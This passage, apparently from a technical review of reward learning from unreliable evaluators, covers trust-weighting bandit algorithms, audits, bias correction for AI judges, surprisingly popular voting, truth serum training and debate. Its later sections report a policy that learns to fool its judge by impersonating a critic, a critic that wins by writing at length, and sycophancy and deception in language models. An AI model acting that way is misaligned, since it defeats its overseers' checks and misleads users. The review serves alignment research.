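An evaluator could keep a bias that large only if its errors followed the audit's errors, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty reference book. A constant bias unrelated to the audit's errors produces an average error at least as large as the bias, so an evaluator with such a bias above σ loses weight. With bell-shaped audit noise, evaluators with smaller biases also lose weight, but slowly. At η = 0.5, and again with 80% of evaluators biased, the biased group's weight takes about 150 audits to fall to 1% of the truthful group's if the bias is half a point, and about 3,800 if it is a tenth of a point. The bandit runs had only about 500 audits.

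Dishonest evaluators also have less reason to reform than the paper suggests. An evaluator who becomes honest stops losing weight relative to the truthful ones but never regains the weight already lost.

### Trust that depends on the context

Ghasemi and Crowley's follow-up paper replaces the single trust weight with a separate prediction for each context. Its algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, builds on LinUCB, a standard method for contextual bandits in which reward is a linear function of known features. Each round works as follows:

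1. The agent sees the context. For each evaluator, a classifier predicts whether that evaluator is trustworthy there.
2. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward, after adding an allowance for uncertainty.
3. The evaluators score the action, and the agent updates its reward estimate, giving little weight to scores from evaluators it distrusts in this context.
4. On a small share of rounds, an audit shows which evaluators were close to the truth, and the agent retrains the classifiers.

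The follow-up paper proves that, with high probability, latent regret over T rounds is at most about

√(Tk/p) + d√T + εT,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible regret is T.

The first term is the loss from trusting the wrong evaluators while the classifiers are still learning. Here p is the share of rounds with an audit, and k (the VC dimension) measures how complicated the classifiers' boundary between trustworthy and untrustworthy contexts can be. After n audits, a classifier is wrong on a fraction of contexts that is roughly √(k/n). Since n is about p times the number of rounds so far, adding up these errors over T rounds gives √(Tk/p), up to a constant factor. Evaluators whose reliability follows a simple pattern therefore take fewer audits to learn about than ones whose reliability varies from topic to topic in a complicated way.

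The second term is the usual one for learning a reward that depends on d features. The third comes from ε, the bias the method allows in an evaluator it classifies as trustworthy, and it keeps growing in proportion to T.

With 20 features, a straight boundary (so k is also about 20), a 5% audit rate and 5,000 rounds, the first two terms are each about 1,400. Together they allow a loss of 57% of the maximum, which is a very weak guarantee. Over 500,000 rounds they allow 6%. But if ε is 0.1, the third term adds another 10% however long training lasts.

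### Why false trust costs more than false distrust

Suppose 100 honest scores for the agreeing response average 4 points, and each has a typical error of 1 point, so their mean is off by about 0.1. If the agent wrongly distrusts three quarters of these evaluators, the mean of the remaining 25 scores is off by about 0.2, and collecting more scores will reduce that error. If the agent instead wrongly trusts 25 extra evaluators who each add 5 points to their scores, the mean rises to 5, and collecting more scores in the same proportions won't correct it.

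The follow-up paper proves the same contrast for its linear model. Wrongly trusting an evaluator pulls the estimate towards the wrong value and can make regret grow in proportion to T. Wrongly distrusting one leaves the estimate centred on the right value but multiplies the regret from learning by 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of the information kept. For example, discarding three quarters of the information doubles this regret. The paper therefore recommends a strict threshold for trust.

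A strict threshold for trusting evaluators does little harm only if the agent still has evaluators to learn from. If the agent distrusts every honest evaluator on medical questions, it has to extrapolate from other subjects, which works in a linear simulation but may not work for a language model.

### A test with two honest evaluators in ten

The main simulation, with 20 features and five actions, uses the panel of ten described earlier: two honest evaluators, three part-time liars who invert the reward in half of all contexts, and five who rate everything near 1. The paper describes this as an 80% adversarial panel on which the mean, median and majority vote all fail "by construction".

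For the mean, that is true in only half of the contexts. Let R be an action's true reward, and suppose that inverting it means reporting 1 − R. Where the three part-time liars are truthful, the mean score is

0.2R + 0.3R + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5R,

which ranks the actions correctly. Where they invert the reward, it is

0.2R + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.1R,

which reverses the ranking.

| True reward | Mean where the liars are truthful | Mean where they invert |
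|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The five evaluators who rate everything near 1 have no effect on the order.

In this test, CESA-LinUCB's latent regret levelled off near 100, while the regret of ordinary LinUCB and of a version using the median kept growing linearly. The honest evaluators ended up with most of the weight, and the weight of the part-time liars varied with the context.

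But the test doesn't show that trust has to depend on context. Two of the evaluators are honest everywhere, so ESA should also be able to identify them using a single weight per evaluator. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a part-time liar's average error is about 0.25 larger than an honest evaluator's. At η = 0.5, about 40 audits would cut the liars' weight to 1% of the honest pair's. A better test would use a panel in which each evaluator is reliable on a different subject. All the evaluators could then have the same average error, in which case ESA's weights would not consistently favor any of them.

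The paper also lists as a baseline an agent that ignores the evaluators and learns only from the audits. It rightly calls this one of the two most informative baselines, but its discussion of the results never mentions how that agent did. The omission matters because the true reward in the simulation is a linear function of 20 features. If an audit reveals the exact reward, 20 sufficiently different audits determine the function. At a 5% audit rate, that takes about 400 rounds, after which the evaluators have nothing to add. In realistic tasks the reward is far more complicated, and evaluators' scores should be more useful, but this experiment can't show by how much.

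### How many audits are enough?

In the simulation, the classifiers failed to learn whom to trust when audits covered less than about 1% of rounds. Performance improved steeply up to about 5% and then levelled off. The paper concludes that auditing one interaction in 20 is enough.

Those percentages shouldn't be carried over to other settings, since a classifier learns from the number of audits, whatever share of the rounds they make up. If these runs lasted 5,000 rounds, as the paper's test with different numbers of features did, 1% is 50 audits and 5% is 250. Over a million rounds, 250 audits would be 0.025%. The regret bound also suggests why more audits stopped helping. With k = d, its first two terms are equal when p = 1/d, which is 5% for 20 features. Beyond that point, learning the reward costs more than learning whom to trust. (The constants missing from the bound could shift that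 point considerably.)

Learning whom to trust is harder in divergence regions that rarely come up. If audits cover 5% of rounds at random and the region contains 1% of contexts, only one round in 2,000 produces an audit there. Learning whom to trust in the region from 24 such audits would take about 48,000 rounds and 2,400 audits overall. By then the agent would have met about 480 cases in the region. At 3 points per mistake, as in the blue-vein example, it could have lost up to about 1,440 points.

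That loss doesn't depend on how rare the region is. At a 5% audit rate, an average of 20 cases from the region come up for each one audited, whether this takes a day or a year. Rarity mainly increases the number of audits done elsewhere, but it also makes the region easier to miss altogether when the budget is fixed. If a region makes up 1% of cases, a hundred random audits miss it 37% of the time, and three hundred miss it 5% of the time.

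A developer who suspects where the region lies can do much better. Auditing every case in a region that contains 1% of cases would use only a fifth of a budget that covers 5% of them. Obvious places to start are prompts in which the user asserts a checkable belief and tasks where the user can't see what the assistant did.

### Auditing the doubtful cases

When nobody knows where the region lies, an algorithm can look for suspicious cases. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label pairs of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with the label. Pairs near the bottom, where the two conflicted, were the most likely to be mislabelled. People labelled some of these, and the algorithm reversed the labels at the very bottom. The researchers then retrained the reward model on a cleaner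 selection of pairs, counting each human label several times.

On HH-RLHF, this raised agreement with the human labels from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled only 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labelled. Labels placed this way raised accuracy 15.9 times as much per label as randomly placed ones on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Five rounds of retraining without new human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

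This is a very good way to find scattered mistakes, but it's poorly suited to finding a consistent bias. If the labelling model always favours agreement with a certain kind of false belief, the reward model will learn the same preference. The two models will then agree on the affected pairs, which will rank near the top, where people check very few. Xu and colleagues do check a sample there, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 160 pairs in a dataset of 160,000. If 1% of the confident labels were wrong, a sample of 160 would contain no errors 20% of the time, and one or two errors would be unlikely to cause concern.

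Auditing only the cases where evaluators disagree has the same weakness. On one task, the nine AI judges discussed earlier were wrong in about 9% of the cases where they all agreed. A developer who wants to find shared errors should therefore reserve some audits for a random sample of confident, unanimous judgments, even though most of them will be right.

*RLTHF* also used existing human labels as the standard in its experiments, so the results measure how much annotation effort it takes to reproduce the human consensus. They can't show whether the method would find a mistake that most raters had made.

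### When the audit is wrong

An audit has more influence than any evaluator, so a biased audit can do more damage than a biased evaluator. Suppose three evaluators correctly give the blue-vein correction 7 points, while the other seven and the auditor share a misconception and give it 4. At η = 0.5, four such audits reduce the honest evaluators' share of the weight from 30% to about 0.1%. In the gridworld, a single audit that wrongly reported −1 for lava would remove the truthful evaluators' influence as quickly as a correct audit removes the liars'. Limiting how much one audit can change a weight would prevent this but would slow learning from correct audits.

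Even an audit that is right on average can mislead ESA. Suppose its score is 1 point too low nine times out of ten and 9 points too high the tenth time. Measured against the audit, a truthful evaluator has an average error of 1.8, while one who always scores 1 point too low has an average error of 1. ESA would gradually shift its trust to the biased evaluator, because its update rewards closeness to the audit's typical value. Using squared errors would favour the truthful evaluator here, but would also give a single extreme audit even more influence.

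CESA-LinUCB assumes that audits give at least a weak signal about which evaluators are trustworthy. If an audit classifies an evaluator correctly with probability ½ + γ, the number of audits needed grows roughly with 1/γ². Audits that are right 60% of the time would require about 16 times as many as audits that are right 90% of the time. If audits are right less than 50% of the time, adding more makes misclassification more likely. The follow-up paper explicitly excludes adversaries who corrupt the audits.

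An accurate audit can also give a misleading impression of an evaluator. If it checks only the action the agent chose, an evaluator who rates every action near 1 will look accurate whenever the agent has chosen well. Such evaluators become harder to detect as the agent improves. Auditing some rejected actions as well would expose them.

### From simulations to real raters

These papers test ESA and CESA-LinUCB only with simulated evaluators, and in the contextual test the mixture of evaluators stays fixed, which the follow-up paper acknowledges as a limitation.

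In the simulations, all ten evaluators score every action, so one audit tests all of them, but in most preference datasets only one or a few people judge each comparison. If audits cover 5% of comparisons and each rater needs 24 audits, each rater has to judge about 480 comparisons. Users in the early Chatbot Arena data cast fewer than three votes each on average. Estimating trust separately for each subject would require even more comparisons per rater.

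These methods are therefore better suited to small professional teams and panels of AI judges, which can score the same cases repeatedly. With a large crowd, a developer could learn how much to trust each group, such as people with medical training, but would miss differences within groups.

### Correcting biased judgements

A developer can also estimate a judge's bias and subtract it, instead of deciding whom to trust. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People label 500 of those pairs and pick the longer response in 50%, while the judge picks it in 70% of the same 500. Subtracting the 20-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 50% for the whole set. This removes the bias using only 500 human labels, and the judge's labels on all 10,000 pairs keep the estimate precise.

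In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to direct preference optimisation. They calculate the training loss on the AI labels, then subtract an estimate of how much those labels distort it. The estimate comes from pairs that have both an AI label and a reliable one. The responses in these pairs may differ in kind from those in the AI-labelled set, so the method gives more weight to pairs that resemble that set.

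The judges in the experiments were deliberately biased towards the first response, longer responses or familiar text, and they agreed with the reliable labels only 63% to 67% of the time. In every column of the table except the last, 20% of the labels are reliable.

| Task and measure | Labels simply mixed | With the correction | All labels reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive sentiment | 92.6% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
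| Summaries, win rate | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, win rate | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 61% of the gap. The dialogue gain is close to the margin of error, and each result comes from a single trained model. For summaries and dialogue, the "reliable" labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the results. When a different model judged the summaries, the gain was 2.2 points, and with only 5% reliable labels it was 0.4 points, small enough to be due to chance.

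A correction that is accurate on average can still fail in a rare region. Five hundred reliable labels contain only about five from a region with 1% of the prompts, too few to estimate the judge's bias there. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models how often a judge accepts correct and incorrect outputs, and one version allows these rates to differ between parts of the data. That version needs enough evidence from each part.

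Correcting an apparent bias is risky without first checking that it is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges' preference for longer text. On a set of news summaries, people also scored longer summaries higher (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction reduced the method's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. With a few verified comparisons between long and short responses, the developer would have known not to apply it.

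### Training on verified and unverified problems together

The same combination can help models that learn from their own majority answers. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems with and without known answers. Throughout training, their method tracks the share of samples for each problem that match the known answer, or the majority answer if none is known. Of the problems without known answers, it trains only on those where this share changes much as it does for problems with known answers.

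| Training problems | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unverified, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 verified | 39.4% |
| 1,000 verified and 3,000 unverified, simply combined, best method | 40.0% |
| 1,000 verified and 3,000 unverified, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 verified | 43.1% |
| 4,000 verified and 12,000 unverified, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 verified | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 verified problems helped more than training on 45,000 unverified ones. Adding unverified problems without selecting them barely helped, but TraPO, which selects them, got most of the benefit of verifying all 4,000 problems with only 1,000 verified answers. The larger TraPO run was slightly behind full verification on two tests, AIME 2024 and AMC, so the abstract's claim that it won on every test is overstated.

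TraPO's selection works on average. Accuracy was over 40 points higher on the 10% of unverified problems whose histories best matched the verified ones than on the 10% that matched worst. But a wrong answer that steadily takes over a model's samples can have the same history as a right one, so some confident errors will pass the filter.

Other recent methods use verified answers to train or stabilize a judge. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples of correct and incorrect reasoning, then keeps only the unverified reasoning the classifier accepts with high confidence. The resulting accuracy was comparable to that achieved with 10 to 15 times as many labels. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) combines rewards for verified answers with an AI judge's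 scores on unlabelled problems. The verified rewards made the judge's signal more stable, and the combination improved results by 5 to 10 percentage points on several reasoning tasks.

These savings may not extend to measuring how good the newest models are. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This is consistent with the larger savings in training, where a model can improve a great deal from imperfect labels. But to check whether the improvement is real, a developer whose judge is no more accurate than the model must still verify at least half as many answers as they would without a judge.

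## Getting better judgements from evaluators

Audits help a developer decide which evaluators to trust. A developer can also try to improve the judgements by asking evaluators for more than a verdict or giving them more information before they decide.

### The surprisingly popular answer

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will say yes. The rule is to pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

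In their model, two thirds of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 20 in 21 (95%) would if it were. People know both figures but not which case is real, and their shared starting odds are 7 to 5 in favour of yes. Each person then gets one piece of private evidence, such as a vague memory of Harrisburg. Yes voters end up two thirds sure of their answer, so they expect a yes vote of

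2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86%.

No voters are five sixths sure of theirs, and expect

1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 67% = 71%.

The average prediction is that 81% will vote yes, but only 67% do. "No" gets 33% of the vote, more than the predicted 19%, so the rule picks "no".

The second column below shows their model of a question whose answer really is yes, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
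|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so any method that uses only those must get one of the questions wrong. This is the same kind of two-worlds argument that showed why scores alone can't reveal a wrong majority. The rule avoids this limitation because it also uses the predictions, which differ.

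The proof for two possible answers starts from the fact that the right answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than it would in the world where it is wrong. People aren't sure which world they are in, so their predictions fall between those two figures. On average, they therefore underestimate the vote for the right answer.

### When the knowledgeable minority loses

The proof assumes a very large group of people who share the same starting beliefs, know how the vote would split in each possible world, and update correctly on independent evidence. With more than two answers, the people who vote for an answer must also think it more likely than everyone else does.

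Real people don't need to do these calculations exactly, but those who know the truth must realise that it is unpopular. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the agreeing response about blue veins and expect 90% of raters to do the same. If the other 20% expect the agreeing response to get 80%, the average prediction is 88%. The agreeing response gets less support than predicted, so the correction wins. If the other 20% instead assume that most raters also know the truth, and predict 30%, the average falls to 78% and the agreeing response wins.

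Careless predictions push the result back towards the majority. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" wins if more than about 46% of people predict an even split. Dishonest predictions can do the same. If every "yes" voter claimed to expect 50%, the average prediction would drop to 57%, and "yes" would win.

The impossibility result therefore still applies if there are no limits on what evaluators can predict. The rule replaces the assumption that most evaluators are right with an assumption about how they form their predictions. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging manipulation with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly common answers. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) uses a similar idea to design a voting mechanism for voters who may act strategically.

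Across 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on the capitals but only 14% on the trivia, where people usually predicted a split between 40% and 60%, which gave the rule little information. The questions were also unusually favourable to the rule. Every capitals question named the state's largest city, and the researchers chose trivia on which the majority in a pilot study had been wrong about half the time. On questions where the majority is usually right, the rule would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct answer.

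The rule has done less well with language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found it no better than a majority vote, and suggests this is because models have weaker systematic biases than people. That explanation seems to conflict with other studies, which have measured shared errors among AI judges. Another possible reason is that this version calculated the probability of each model's answer given another model's answer, instead of asking for predictions. If those probabilities came only from the models' answers, they added no information beyond those answers.

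The rule is best suited to misconceptions that most raters share and a minority recognises. It might also help when raters endorse a user's false belief out of politeness. If 80% of raters endorse whatever the user believes and the rest vote honestly, a true belief gets 100% of the vote and a false one gets 80%. Raters who are unsure whether the belief is true will predict something in between, so when it is false, the correction gets more votes than predicted, which makes it surprisingly popular. But the rule can't recover knowledge that no rater has. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to rankings, the form that much RLHF feedback takes. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a language model on surprisingly popular verdicts from human raters.

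### Rewarding surprising answers in training

Developers can, however, apply the truth serum to a model's own answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on true-or-false questions in which the user had stated an opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. The reward for an answer was

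ln(actual share / predicted share),

plus a term for the accuracy of the prediction.

Suppose 70% of responses adopt the user's false belief, and every response predicts that 80% will. The truth serum gives the sycophantic responses a score of ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 and the others ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.41, whereas training on the majority answer would reward the sycophantic ones. But if every response predicts 60%, the truth serum also rewards sycophancy, because the sycophantic responses score +0.15 and the others −0.29. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this to happen early in training, before the predictions became accurate, and they observed a temporary rise in sycophancy.

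On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers, yet it worked about as well as two methods that did. A related scoring system that doesn't use predictions had a similar effect, so a bonus for rare answers may matter more than the predictions.

This method addresses the model's tendency to please the user, but not its misconceptions, because the reward depends only on what the model already believes. If all 64 responses confidently give and predict the same wrong answer, they all receive zero reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that reversed every answer would receive the same reward as an honest one, although training that starts from a mostly honest model is unlikely to produce such a model.

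*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a different reward, based on how much one model's answer helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned to deceive recovered most of its lost truthfulness after training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This worked even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. The theory behind the method guarantees that honesty is the best strategy if the models share the same background beliefs, and approximately the best if the pool of models is large and varied. But the method rewards honest reports of belief, and if most of the models share a misconception, an answer that repeats it may be very useful for predicting the others.

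### Experts and practice

Hiring experts is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge, but experts can share a bias too. In one study by Prelec and colleagues, 20 art professionals were better than students at telling expensive works from cheap ones. Both groups still guessed too low, probably because everyone knows that expensive works are rare. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, while the professionals' majority vote had only a 10% chance of doing so. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

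Ordinary raters can also improve with practice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check sentences from Google's Gemini models by searching the web. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, which used more practised workers from the same pool. Some of the rise may come from changes in who took part.

Expert and practised raters still have reasons to reward agreement. Access to sources is also not enough on its own to ensure accurate judgements. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment could look facts up but still missed most of the errors in assertive text.

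### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted sources and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. People did better on these difficult sentences, so the researchers tested what kind of help people needed with them and let the AI decide the rest.

| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the AI was right | Rater accuracy when the AI was wrong |
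|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdicts made them follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which defeats the purpose of having a human rater.

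Deference is especially damaging to a panel, because every rater who sees the same verdict makes the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of sentences. Rater accuracy is 71% on those and 62% on the others without assistance, and 86% and 48% with the AI's verdict. (The 48% is invented, and the calculation assumes that raters err independently within each group of sentences.)

| | Average rater | Majority of 11 |
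|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67% | 88% |
| AI verdict shown | 71% | 78% |

Showing raters the verdict makes each of them more accurate on average but makes the panel less accurate. A developer who tested only individual raters would conclude that showing the verdict was a good idea.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance. The assisted ratings came from a later round, so practice may explain part of that gain. In the last round, the evidence no longer helped, and raters who saw the full output with verdicts and confidence scores were less accurate than those with no assistance. The answers treated as correct came from careful human raters, so the researchers couldn't detect mistakes those raters shared. They used these judgements to measure accuracy and did not train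 a policy on them.

### Critiques and counter-evidence

A critique is useful only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what the critic says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

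In three of the five pairs, the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. In the other two, the critic had no measurable effect. It was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one critique may be enough.

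Critiques can also target unanimous errors, which a search for disagreement would miss. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), AI models that all gave the same answer to a medical question then received evidence retrieved to challenge it. They abandoned wrong answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, but right ones only 3.3% to 5.5%. Asking them to reconsider without the evidence had no effect.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence overturns 20% of the wrong ones and 4.4% of the right ones. That is 20 wrong answers and about 40 right ones. About a third of the overturned answers were therefore wrong, compared with a tenth of all the unanimous answers, so overturned answers are good candidates for an audit. But 80 wrong answers remain. The method finds some shared errors that a vote would miss, provided good evidence against them exists and the search finds it.

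### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Experiments often compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where the rater sees only the output of the model being evaluated.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The adviser had large effects in both directions, however. People's final answers were right 74.7% of the time when they started out wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, but only 49.3% of the time when they started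 out right and the adviser argued for the falsehood.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. The participants were mostly wrong at the start, and about half held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

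| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised evaluators' average accuracy from below one half to above it, which makes pooling their judgements useful. Before the debates, the majority vote was right less than half the time, and afterwards it was more accurate than the average individual. The comparison with a single adviser is weaker evidence, because the single-adviser group started 10 points higher and had less room to improve. With about a hundred people in each condition, the difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance.

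Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. Among AI judges, it could be harmful. In panels of seven copies of the same model, some of which the researchers had instructed to hold a false belief, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in a wrong minority. Discussion helped in panels that mixed different models, where judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and those in a wrong minority 27.8%. Requiring panels of three identical judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

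Debate had mixed effects on AI judges that had not been told to hold a particular belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Both are older models, and a stronger judge might use the arguments better.

Debate can give judges knowledge they lack and weaken a misconception, even one that most of them hold. The judges in these experiments had no user to please, so the results don't show whether debate would stop someone from rewarding flattery about their own work. If every judge reads the same debate, a persuasive falsehood can mislead them all.

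### Training a policy against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a policy on mathematics problems. One model both wrote solutions and criticised them, while a weaker model judged each solution eight times. The writer's reward was the share r of verdicts that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

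Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the policy kept most of its gains. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

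The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. Telling it to say when a solution was correct made no lasting difference, because objecting brought more reward. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

The critic makes it harder for a policy to win approval by sounding convincing, but it doesn't remove errors that the policy, critic and judge share. Mathematics is also a favourable test because a critic can point to a specific faulty step. Personal advice, where flattery is most tempting, may have no such step. The researchers leave sycophancy to future work.
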